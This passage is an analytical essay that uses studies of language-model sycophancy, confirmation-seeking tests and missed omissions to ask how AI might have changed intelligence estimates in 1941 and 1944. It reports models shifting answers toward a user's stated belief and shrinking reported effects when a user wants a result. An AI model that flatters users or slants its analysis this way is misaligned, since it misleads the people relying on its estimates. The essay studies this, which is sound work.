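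How much Stalin's opinion should have changed the model's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely he was to believe in blackmail if it was Germany's real plan than if it was not. He had his own reasons to think a two-front war irrational, so he would probably have believed in blackmail either way. In that case the ratio was close to 1, and the model should have left its estimate almost unchanged unless the staff officer also supplied the evidence behind Stalin's opinion.

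Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a similar test. They call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reasoning worse, for example by leaving out a relevant alternative. By this standard, a summary could be sycophantic even if every sentence in it were true.

Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish flattery from uncertainty. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how consistent the answers were, then suggested a different, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched in 10% of cases on average when their earlier answers had all agreed, and in 38% when they had varied. Much of the switching is therefore associated with uncertainty, as the models' defenders would expect.

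But allowing for uncertainty removed little of the overall problem. On medical diagnoses, the models switched in 31% of all cases and in 29% of those where they had been completely consistent. The suggestion also came without supporting evidence. Some movement towards a user's belief may be rational, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models often moved further than Bayes' rule would justify.

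Suppressing the tendency could also make a model less responsive to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models give the user's position too much weight through the same general process they use to take in other information. In its experiments, deference to users and updating on other sources rose and fell together and relied on overlapping parts of the model. Training a model to ignore Stalin's opinion might therefore also have made it slower to respond to a good report from Berlin.

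Researchers disagree about how closely deference to sources is linked to agreement with users. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) holds that the two are not interchangeable. Yao and colleagues found that they have separate origins, which also suggests that a developer could make a model give way less in conversation without much harming how it weighs claims in the prompt. The developer would need to test both behaviours, because a model that never changed its answer would look perfectly resistant to flattery.

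### How leading models compare

Leading models now differ widely in how much their answers shift with the user's apparent belief. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 claims, using prompts in which the user seemed anything from sceptical to convinced. They screened out prompts that contained new evidence. Other models judged how likely the user seemed to think each claim was and how likely the answer made it sound.

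The score is the slope between the two judgements in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's attitude makes no difference on average, and a score of 20 means that the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's view. These are the results for six leading models in August 2026:

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
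| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more when the user gave them a task that assumed the claim was true. Following a mistaken assumption is sometimes harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered. The rankings were stable, but using one judge instead of the other changed the task scores by 6 to 34 points.

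*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) reports the closest experiment to giving two analysts the same file. Allen and Peterson gave 14 models artificial data on hospital prices before and after a merger, in which prices rose in three of six departments. They used the same data with different prompts. One asked the model to determine the merger's effect on prices, and another said "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Several of the most accurate models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, reported much smaller effects under the second prompt.

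Allen and Peterson suggest that the skill that helps a model analyse data may also help it detect what the user hopes to hear. But a more capable model is not necessarily more deferential. Claude Fable 5, which is newer and more capable than the models they tested, had the lowest score for deference in conversation among the leading models in the later study. It scored higher on tasks, so some of the problem remains.

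A single score can also hide differences in how a model responds to different kinds of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven leading models on moral dilemmas and arithmetic. On the dilemmas, the models that shifted most when a user stated the opposite opinion were generally not those that shifted most when a user merely disputed the answer. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero across ten of the models.

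The effects were also about 40 percentage points larger on dilemmas where a model's own answers had been divided than on those where they had been unanimous. One model, Opus 5, did not change its answers in either case. The others were most easily swayed on close questions, and whether Germany was about to attack was a close question for most of June 1941.

### The same file with two prompts

Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that a 9 June article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" as commanders come to rely on automated systems. The article argued that sycophantic models could reinforce prejudices, ignore alternatives and validate choices that commanders had already made, leading to tactical and strategic miscalculation. It did not measure how military models behave.

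The experiments above do not measure that either. They mostly used personal advice, moral dilemmas, test questions or claims about public issues. An intelligence estimate involves conflicting reports, deliberate lies and an answer that nobody can yet check, so applying the results to 1941 is inference.

Suppose a model had the full Soviet file on the evening of 21 June and did not know what happened next. An officer might ask it to compare the explanations for the German build-up and estimate the chance of an attack within days. Or the officer might write, "Comrade Stalin considers the build-up a means of pressure and the reported dates a British provocation. Prepare a summary for him on that basis."

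The first prompt is a request for the comparison that Golikov's summaries lacked. The final week's evidence favoured invasion, so a capable model would probably have put the chance of an attack at 50% or higher. That estimate would have contradicted Stalin, and producing it would have required no courage.

The second prompt states the leader's view and sets a task that depends on it. The Pander Score can be used to roughly estimate the possible effect. Suppose the file supported a 60% chance of invasion, and the prompt conveyed that Stalin was 95% sure there would be none. A model with a score of 1 would put the chance at about 59%, one with a score of 19 at about 46%, and one with a score of 70 at about 16%. These calculations apply an average from other subjects to a single case, so they show only how much the choice of model and wording could matter.

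The second model could have accurately reported Germany's supply problems, the missed invasion dates and Britain's interest in a Soviet-German war, but left out the German ships' hurried departure from Riga. A better model would have prepared the summary and added that the latest evidence pointed to an invasion. In one of Botas and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 similarly produced the health sign a user had asked for but corrected an exaggerated number.

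If the model had passed this test and given Stalin a 60% estimate, he might have replied "Disinformation!", as he did to Fitin. That reply disputes the source and offers another explanation, and models that withstand the first kind of pressure may still give way to this one. Fitin was frightened but still vouched for his source. Many current models would probably have been less firm, at least if Stalin had continued the conversation.

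The officer could have run both prompts many times and compared the estimates. Because the file was the same, any consistent difference would have shown how much Stalin's opinion was affecting the answer. Golikov could not have rewritten his March summary as if he didn't know what Stalin thought. The test takes little effort, but it will be run only if someone in the leader's own administration wants the result.

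### An adviser the leader can replace

An adviser's *principal* is the person or organization the adviser works for. Stalin was Golikov's principal and would have been the model's too. Developers usually try to make models follow their principals' legitimate instructions, so a leader can get a model to agree by instructing it to, without retraining it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the model was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instruction, and 9% when told to put agreement first. A suitable instruction can therefore make a model much more likely to disagree, but whoever controls the instruction can also make it much less likely to do so.

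Users might not choose the accurate version. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with these versions of the model. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, including the one with no special instruction. A leader who felt the same way could change the instruction or buy another model.

Governments are already arranging to have that choice. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes agreements announced in May under which eight companies would supply AI for classified American military networks. The US defence department said that using several suppliers would help it avoid depending on any one. This is sensible, and comparing different models might reveal errors, but an official who dislikes one model's estimate may also have another to consult.

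Replacing a model would be easier and less noticeable than removing Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's outspoken predecessor. It could also affect more of the government at once. If every Soviet agency had used the same model with the same instruction to respect the leader's assessment, the model might have softened the June warning from Berlin before Fitin saw it.

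## Operation Fortitude and the Normandy landings, 1944

On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy and began the liberation of western Europe. Operation Fortitude, the deception that covered the landings, had two parts. Fortitude North feigned a threat to Norway. Fortitude South aimed to convince Germany that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest to England, and to keep German divisions waiting there after the real invasion had begun.

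Stalin rejected true reports in 1941, but the German command in 1944 had very few true reports from Britain to reject. British intelligence controlled Germany's agents there, and German aircraft could rarely observe the south of England, so a careful reader of the German file would mostly have been reading information the British had invented. To do better than the Germans, a model would have had to look for evidence against the theory that the main landing would come at Calais, in sources the British had not prepared.

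### The invented army group

The German theory that the Allies would land at Calais was reasonable. Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, argued on 5 June that Calais offered the shortest sea crossing and the shortest route to Germany's industrial heart, according to *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, Tidewater's forum summary of an article by Craig Bickell. Rundstedt would have attacked there in the place of Montgomery, who led the Allied landing forces. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* explains that Allied planners followed Magruder's principle and set out to reinforce the Germans' belief.

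*Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) describes a two-part deception. Before the landings, the Allies suggested that their main assault would strike the Pas de Calais about 45 days after the real invasion date. Once troops were ashore in Normandy, the Allies suggested that this landing was a diversion to draw German reserves away from Calais.

Both parts needed an army that could attack Calais. The Allies created the First United States Army Group in south-east England from real and invented formations, and gave it a famous commander, General George Patton. From 24 April a small team of radio operators imitated the traffic of an army group of 150,000 men. The pretence closely followed real operations. A message about the false army group, described by the Eisenhower Foundation (2025), gives permission to break the radio silence ordered on 5 June for the actual invasion. Dummy landing craft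 lay in the estuaries in case a German aircraft got through.

German intelligence relied most on its agents. By August 1940, every German agent in Britain was a double agent working for the British. The Twenty Committee (XX, for "double cross") decided what mixture of truth and falsehood the agents would send. One agent, code-named Brutus, was a Polish air force officer who claimed to be a liaison officer at Patton's headquarters. Another, Garbo, was a Spaniard named Juan Pujol. He and his British case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents by 1944, according to *Agent GARBO*, an account by MI5, the British security service.

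In late April 1944 Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area. One was actually in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. Brutus confirmed the move a few days later, and the Germans took this as independent corroboration, although the same committee had approved both reports.

To keep the agents credible, the British let them send true information too late for the Germans to use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, Garbo posted an accurate warning timed to arrive after they began. His German controllers replied that his last reports had been "magnificent". He also had permission to warn of the Normandy landings a few hours ahead. Berlin did not get that warning in time, and Garbo's reputation rose. Accounts differ on whether the German radio station in Madrid failed to listen or was slow to decode the message.

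### Garbo's report of 9 June

Garbo sent his most important message by radio just before midnight on 8 June, according to Tavares, though MI5 dates it to 9 June. He claimed to have consulted his agents and pointed out that Patton's forces had not moved. He concluded that the Normandy operations were "designed to draw off enemy reserves in order to attack in another place", very probably the Pas de Calais.

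German intelligence in Madrid used the Enigma cipher machine to forward the report to Berlin, and the British intercepted it. According to an annotated copy of the intercept in an article archived by News Sniffer, the addressee was probably General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations. Jodl passed the report to Hitler by 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning, Hitler had cancelled an order to send reinforcements to Normandy, stopping the 1st SS Panzer Division, a powerful armoured unit.

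Other reports arrived in the same hours as Garbo's, so although the timing suggests that Garbo persuaded Hitler, it can't show which report did, or whether he needed much persuading. Tidewater credits a message from Brutus, who on the night of 8 June quoted Patton as wanting to begin operations around Calais. Karl Heinz Kraemer, a German agent in Stockholm whom the British did not control, had also concluded that Normandy was a diversion. A second German agent there forecast attacks on Norway and Denmark, which supported the idea of further landings, but not at Calais.

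### How the Allies checked their story

Hitler had already described the plan that Fortitude was meant to make him believe. On 27 May he told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that the Allies would first establish bridgeheads in Normandy and Brittany and then open "an all-out second front across the Straits of Dover" (quoted in WW2 Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing*). American codebreakers regularly read Oshima's radio traffic, according to *Bodyguard of Lies*, Bowen's review of Anthony Cave Brown's book of the same name. The Allies could therefore learn what Hitler expected from his conversations with Oshima.

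British codebreakers were also reading Enigma messages, often as fast as the German recipients. Tavares calls the result a closed loop, in which the committee sent a false report through an agent, read what German intelligence made of it, and adjusted the next one. In the north, for example, decrypts showed that the Germans believed there was a full British army supported by an American corps, so the agents reported both. If the Germans doubted a report, Garbo could blame an invented sub-agent and disown him.

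*Second World War Deception*, an American study of six operations, lists seven reasons for Allied success, among them control of the main channels of information and better feedback. The British could choose what the Germans heard through these channels, then use the feedback to see which parts of the story needed more support.

### The count of Allied divisions

A second landing was believable only if the Allies had enough troops left for it. Tavares reports that German intelligence counted 55 divisions in Britain in January 1944, when there were 37, and 79 in May, when there were 52. About eight divisions landed in Normandy on the first day. By the German count, some 70 remained in Britain, with no obvious purpose except a landing elsewhere.

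Invented units account for much of the excess in German estimates of Allied strength. Cave Brown's book gives another cause, which Bowen repeats with the caution "if true". According to the book, Colonel von Roenne, who headed army intelligence on the western Allies, learned early in 1944 that the SS intelligence service was halving his estimates before passing them on. He began doubling them to compensate, so the estimates passed on were too high once the SS stopped halving them.

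The two totals give this story little support, because the German count was 49% too high in January and 52% too high in May. If uncorrected doubling had begun between those months, the error should have grown much more. Von Roenne may still have inflated particular reports, but the agents and the false radio traffic could have produced an error of this size without him.

A model given the figure of 79 divisions would have started from the same error. It could have correctly subtracted the divisions in Normandy and still produced the German staff's conclusion that a large reserve was waiting.

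### How much Fortitude changed

Before the landings, Fortitude South had mixed results. In May the Germans moved one armoured division to Caen, close behind the future British beaches, and another to Le Mans. They also sent an airlanding division to the Cotentin peninsula, where the Americans would land. Daniel and colleagues place the deception about three-quarters of the way from pure confusion to complete misdirection. Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure the Allies would land at Calais, but they still defended other parts of the coast.

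The second part of the story apparently had more effect. According to Bickell, the 1st SS Panzer Division received its first order to move on 8 June, was not free to leave again until 17 June, and reached Normandy on 25 June. The 116th Panzer Division stayed near Calais until 18 July. MI5 says that two armoured and 19 infantry divisions waited there throughout July and August, but Bickell finds that by August the Germans no longer expected a second landing.

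The fact that German divisions waited at Calais does not prove that Fortitude kept them there. Germany also held 250,000 troops in Norway, 150,000 of them to guard against an invasion that Hitler had always feared. The German army's radio interception units in Norway had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians, so they missed false radio traffic intended for them, but the troops stayed in Norway anyway. Some of the divisions at Calais might likewise have stayed without the deception.

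The best evidence that Fortitude had an effect is that the Germans changed their minds. Hitler ordered the 1st SS Panzer Division to move, then stopped it. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that the Germans had at one time intended to send divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy. Fortitude therefore probably delayed at least some reinforcements.

Historians disagree about whether the delay mattered to the outcome. The official British history, as quoted by MI5, says that the missing divisions "really might have tipped the balance". WorldCat's summary of Mary Kathryn Barbier's *D-Day deception* (2009) says that other factors contributed as much or more and that the Allies could have won without the deception. AASSDN's *Plan Fortitude* (2021), which contains extracts from a study by German historians, supports that view, saying that Allied aircraft and naval guns broke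 up every German counterattack, however strong.

The same study argues that German staffs valued radio intercepts and little else. But FAS's *Fortitude South* reports that Rundstedt cited Garbo in accounts of his meetings with the high command, so at least one senior commander took the agent seriously. Bowen seems about right that the Allies would have lost more men and taken longer without the deception, but that calling it decisive may be an exaggeration.

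### A test that both theories pass

In the spring of 1944 Allied aircraft attacked the bridges over the Seine, which flows between the two possible landing areas. Destroying them would cut Normandy off from the German divisions around Calais, but also Calais from the divisions west of the river. A German analyst who expected the landing at Calais could therefore correctly note that the raids fitted that theory.

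The raids were nevertheless useless as a test, because they fitted Normandy just as well. Suppose the analyst gave Calais odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and thought the raids 90% likely under either plan. The likelihood ratio is then:

probability of the raids if Calais is the target ÷ probability if Normandy is = 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1

The odds stay at 4 to 1 however many such raids follow, although the folder of evidence "consistent with Calais" grows thicker.

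Landing craft should have been a better test, because an attack on Calais would need many of them in the ports of south-east England and an army staying in Normandy would not. If the analyst put the chance of seeing many craft there at 90% with an attack on Calais coming and 20% without one, a photograph showing them would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The odds of an attack would rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

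The dummy craft spoiled this test because a photograph would now show craft about 90% of the time whether or not anyone planned to attack Calais. The true ratio was again 1, but an analyst who did not suspect dummies would still multiply by 4.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how deception can be more harmful than simple concealment, because an analyst can run what looks like a proper test and become more confident in the wrong answer.

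### Whether models look for contrary evidence

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. Both the guess and the real rule predict that answer, so its likelihood ratio between them is 1. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because the guess forbids it and a "yes" would prove the guess wrong.

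Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a version of this task with many different rules. They tested eleven models, counting three twice because these were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each played 80 games of up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule.

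The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's guess by the number that agreed with it. A ratio below 1 means that most of the model's tests agreed with its guess. All eleven models scored below 1 under the ordinary instructions, with success rates from 6% to 73%. The table gives some of the results, including those with an added instruction, Think-in-Opposites, which told the model to reverse one property of its previous example.

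| Model | Rule found | Ratio | Rule found, with instruction | Ratio, with instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |

Models that sought more contrary evidence generally found more rules. Wason had seen the same pattern in people. The six of 29 participants whose first announced answer was correct averaged 1.79 on a measure of this, against 0.24 for the rest. Other factors matter too, since step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen3-32B find more rules even though the model made fewer contradicting tests.

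In a second remedy, Dual-Goal, the model had to find two rules at once, the hidden one and its opposite. The six models that reasoned step by step improved from 42% to 56%, averaged over both remedies. The other five improved slightly with Think-in-Opposites but did slightly worse with Dual-Goal.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on answers produced under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, so that they would behave this way without it. The trained models also did so on a different puzzle that required working out which objects switched on a machine. A small model also became better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. After five retries it had solved 60% of a set of competition problems, up from 33%. The gain for a larger model was too small to distinguish from chance.

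The ratio is an imperfect measure of good testing because, as the paper acknowledges, a test that agrees with a guess can still refute it when the truth is narrower than the guess. The Germans effectively ran such a test by waiting for the attack on Calais. They eventually abandoned their theory when the attack it predicted did not come, but this took most of the summer. The models are also no longer the best available, and newer ones may search more evenly.

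### What a model could have found

The rule game suggests what a model might have done for German intelligence, but applying it to 1944 is inference. If analysts had asked a model when the main attack on Calais would come, it would probably have collected signs of an attack on Calais. It would have had a good chance of proposing the landing craft test and several others if they had asked what the Allies would do differently with no second landing planned. A standing instruction to ask the second question in every estimate would have taken little effort.

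Getting truthful answers would have been much harder. German intelligence sent its agents questions about the Allied forces, and the British wrote the replies. If the Germans had followed a model's suggestion and asked Garbo to check whether Patton's divisions existed, he would have confirmed that they did, and the question would have shown the British where the Germans had doubts. The Allies could also have read a sceptical report sent between German headquarters if it went by Enigma. A model that was good at finding weak points in the Calais theory might therefore have helped the Allies fix them.

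Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that any method of combining information is limited by its assumptions, and that wrong ones would mislead even a superintelligent AI. The assumption that mattered here was that the agents in Britain were free. A model could have tested it without asking Britain anything, by comparing the agents' past reports with what Germany later knew:

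- While still in Lisbon and pretending to be in Britain, Garbo had reported a convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta. German submarine command prepared to attack it, but the convoy did not exist.
- Garbo's accurate warnings about North Africa and Normandy had both reached Berlin too late to use.
- Garbo's report of 9 June was extremely long. The historian Terry Crowdy, quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, thinks this should have aroused suspicion, since British agents in occupied Europe had orders to transmit for less than five minutes to avoid detection.

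None of these proves that the British controlled Garbo, since post is slow and real agents make mistakes and take risks. Together, though, they are more likely if the British were running him than if he was free. A model could have considered them together, which his admirers in Madrid did not want to do.

Discrediting the agents would not have refuted the Calais theory, because Rundstedt's geographical arguments did not depend on them. But it would have cast doubt on the count of 79 divisions, and therefore on the reserve that made a second landing possible. And if the British controlled the agents, their agreement on Calais was a reason to doubt that it was the target, since the British were unlikely to reveal their real plan. That inference could have reversed the estimate, but it would have been dangerous to make on thin evidence, because analysts would have read any genuine agent's reports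 as evidence against what he reported.

Prisoners taken in Normandy were another source the committee did not control. Each division that the Germans believed was under Patton but then met in Normandy left one fewer available for Calais. Photographs could also have helped if German aircraft had been able to take enough to show which landing craft never moved.

In the first days after 6 June, a model's assessment would very probably have matched the German view. Nothing in the file strongly contradicted that view, and waiting a few days to see whether Patton moved would have seemed prudent. By the end of June, a model instructed to test the theory and audit the agents might have downgraded a second landing from likely to doubtful. That could have released the 116th Panzer Division some weeks earlier, although the division would still have had to fight under Allied air attack. Erwin Rommel,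 who commanded the forces facing the invasion, stopped believing in a second landing, according to WW2 Days, so at least one influential commander would have been receptive to such an estimate.

The agents' German controllers seem never to have checked Garbo's forecast against events. On 29 July, seven weeks after he predicted an attack on Calais, they told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

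## The German offensive in the Ardennes, December 1944

On 16 December 1944 three German armies attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly, wooded region where Belgium, Luxembourg and Germany meet. Hitler wanted them to cross the river Meuse, capture Antwerp and separate the British forces from the Americans. They struck a thinly held part of the Allied line, where one American corps covered 70 to 90 miles. The Allies eventually stopped them, but suffered about 70,000 casualties and were delayed by four to six weeks. These figures come from *The Ardennes Campaign*, a talk given at the US National Security Agency in 1980 by Forrest Pogue, who had earlier written the US Army's official account of Eisenhower's command.

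Six months earlier, the Allies had seen from decrypted German messages that their Normandy deception was working. In December the decrypts contained no order to attack, and many Allied officers took this as a sign that no attack was coming.

### Why Allied staffs trusted Ultra

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy messages that codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England had decrypted. Most of these messages had been enciphered on the Enigma machine. Unlike an agent, who might lie, or a prisoner, who might know only his own company, a decrypt showed what the enemy was telling his own side. In August 1944 Ultra had given the Allies warning of a German counterattack at Mortain in Normandy. Pogue found that staffs no longer analysed ordinary sources carefully after months of receiving a ready-made account of the intelligence from an Ultra representative.

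Ultra could cover only what the Germans sent by radio. During the retreat across France they had little choice but to use it. By the autumn they were fighting close to home, where they could use telephone and teleprinter lines that Bletchley Park could not tap. Ultra was therefore revealing less about the German army's plans even before Hitler imposed special secrecy on the Ardennes offensive.

### How Germany hid the attack

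Military History Visualized's *Why were the Allies surprised?*, citing the German official history, reports that the Germans kept orders for the offensive off the radio. Hitler was guarding against leaks and ordinary eavesdropping. He did not know that the Allies were reading Enigma, but the radio ban also kept the orders from Ultra.

Very few people knew the plan. Some senior commanders learned their objectives only a week before the attack. According to EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025), ordinary soldiers learned theirs the night before. Units moved into position after dark and were not allowed to light cooking fires. Security detachments could dismiss careless commanders on the spot. The army also pulled Alsatians and others it thought likely to desert out of front-line units.

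Germany could not hide the whole build-up, so it made the build-up look defensive. It code-named the operation "Watch on the Rhine", let the Allies see forces gathering near Cologne, where the Americans were expected to attack, and added an invented 25th Army to those forces. This was misleading deception, and it followed Magruder's principle, since the Allies already assumed that Germany was saving its last reserves to defend the Rhine.

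### The clues and how officers read them

Ultra did contain clues. The head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service reviewed them less than two weeks after the attack in a *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (1944), now in The National Archives. The main ones were these:

- In September Oshima, the Japanese ambassador, reported that Hitler planned a large offensive in the west after the beginning of November.
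- Railway messages showed troop trains unloading west of the Rhine.
- The German air force concentrated fighters in the west and ordered units to prepare them for attacking ground targets.
- German commanders repeatedly asked for aerial reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings, well behind the Ardennes front.
- A decrypt of 10 December revealed that SS formations were keeping radio silence.

After the war, Pogue had an assistant collate every available American intelligence report from 1 September to 16 December, from special battalions up to the supreme commander. He was astonished at how good a picture emerged from prisoners, patrols, spies, air reconnaissance and local people. Allied officers had seen most of this and found a harmless explanation for each part:

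| Clue | Allied reading | German purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Units entering the Ardennes from September | Replacements for units moving out | To build up a force, since some of the others stayed |
| Strict orders to save fuel | Germany was running out | To store fuel for the attack |
| A new panzer army, identified in October | A reserve to meet the next Allied offensive | To lead the attack |

The Americans used the Ardennes to rest tired divisions and break in new ones, and at first assumed the Germans were doing the same, an example of mirror-imaging.

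Edgar Williams, intelligence chief to the British commander, Montgomery, came close to the truth when he wrote that if Hitler were running the war, the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas. But he thought Field Marshal von Rundstedt, a cautious man, was in charge. Rundstedt disliked the plan and wanted a smaller attack around Aachen, but Hitler overruled him. Williams opened his next report with the words "How wrong I was".

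Benjamin Dickson, the intelligence chief of the US First Army, later insisted that he had predicted the attack. By one account, a German-speaking woman told him on 14 December that troops and bridging equipment were massing opposite the Ardennes, but Edwin Sibert, his counterpart at the army group above, dismissed his warning as a hunch. Pogue found that Dickson's report of 10 December pointed to a sector much farther north. Dickson was on leave in Paris when the Germans attacked.

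RealClearHistory's *Bulge Was an Abysmal Allied Intel Failure* (2017) names one exception, Oscar Koch, intelligence chief of Patton's Third Army to the south. Koch saw the build-up opposite the Ardennes as a threat, and Patton had his staff prepare for a possible turn north while still planning their own offensive.

### Whether silence or optimism did more harm

Several officers later blamed too much faith in Ultra. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports Sibert's admission that they had come to rely too much on signals intelligence. It also quotes Adolph Rosengarten, who handled Ultra at First Army, as saying that clues from open sources "were not heeded as no clues came from Ultra". Robert Allen, Koch's assistant, instead blamed commanders and intelligence chiefs who failed to act on the intelligence they had. Both sides had an interest in the explanation they gave.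 Koch had been right, and the others would look better if a source had gone quiet than if they had misread the evidence.

The best evidence for blaming the Ardennes surprise on the lack of warning from Ultra is the German attack towards Colmar on 31 December, when some Ultra was available and the Allies were better prepared. But by then the Allies already knew that Germany could still attack, so the comparison cannot show whether Ultra or this knowledge made the difference.

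Optimism explains more of the failure. The decrypts contained evidence of the build-up, but officers read it as defensive, as they did the reports from patrols and prisoners. First Army was surprised even though Dickson distrusted outside sources and gave his Ultra officer other work. The Allies' own plans also encouraged complacency. According to EUCMH's *American vs. British Intelligence* (2025), staffs concentrated on the areas to the north and south where Eisenhower intended to attack. The lack of a warning from Ultra probably did its harm by protecting this optimism, because officers with doubts could tell themselves that the decrypts would have revealed a planned attack.

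### What silence is worth as evidence

That reassurance was reasonable as long as the Germans used the radio. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of a major attack at 1 to 4, a 20% probability, and believes codebreakers would intercept signs of it nine times in ten. Finding nothing is then 10% likely if an attack is coming and practically certain if none is. So the likelihood ratio is 0.1, which lowers the odds to 1 to 40, a probability of about 2%.

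If the enemy has moved all orders to telephones and couriers, the codebreakers will find nothing either way. The ratio is 1, and the chance of an attack stays at 20%. An analyst who is unsure which situation applies can combine the two. If *r* is the probability that an attacker would stay off the radio:

likelihood ratio of silence = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.1

| Chance that an attacker stays off the radio | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after silence |
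|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.10 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.37 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 12% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

The figures are invented, but under the formula the ratio can never fall below *r*, however good the codebreakers are. If there was a fair chance that the Germans had stopped using the radio, improving Ultra from nine warnings in ten to 99 in 100 would hardly have made a lack of warnings more reassuring.

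An analyst should also distinguish between hearing nothing about an attack and learning, as the Allies did from the decrypt of 10 December, that certain units have stopped transmitting. If SS formations were 60% likely to go silent before an attack and 20% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio was 3, and odds of 1 to 4 on an attack would have risen to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A defensive reserve might also have wanted to hide from Allied bombers, which would bring the ratio closer to 1, but not below it.

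### Whether models notice missing information

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asking what was missing. Answers were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the omissions and lists few things that were not omitted. The best model averaged 71 out of 100, with 95 on number sequences, 87 on poems and 31 on changes to computer code. Three of the models were also tested on inserted text, which they found far more easily, scoring at least 86.

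The proposed explanation is that a model attends to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves no text to attend to. Scores rose considerably when the researchers marked each place where they had removed a line.

Models have since improved on part of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet. The first run went badly, but after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, the model scored 99 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code it scored only 45. It found nearly every missing line but listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, so today's leading models may well do better.

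Intelligence analysts have no complete original to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a harder task that is closer to the analysts' own. Models read the transcript of a medical consultation and judged a clinical note based on it. The study paired each faulty note with a correct one. When the faulty note contained added or altered facts, eight versions of the judge rated it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was missing a fact, they rated it lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

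Rewording the question hardly helped. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The more sensitive version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Part of the gap may exist because the eight original judges had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Still, an analyst could copy the method by listing what an attack would require, such as fuel, bridging equipment and orders, and having a model look for each item.

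Such a model would find no radio orders and would have to infer what their absence meant. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tests this kind of inference. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the full index doesn't contain the phrase, the answer is no, but if only the top 20 search results are available and none contains it, the answer is unknown. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of such cases. The two cases in each pair share the same question and facts, and differ only in how much the evidence covers.

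Without special instructions, the three small models wrongly answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the answer was unknown. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut these error rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. With that help, the models got both members of a pair right at least 95% of the time when the evidence included an explicit statement of whether it was complete. But when only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete, they identified it as incomplete in 7% to 22% of cases.

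Ultra was a source of that second type. Its summaries carried no warning that they excluded anything sent by telephone, so officers had to work that out for themselves. A model given the decrypts in 1944 might have made the same mistake as the officers, and adding a sentence about what Ultra could not intercept might have prevented it.

### What a model could have concluded

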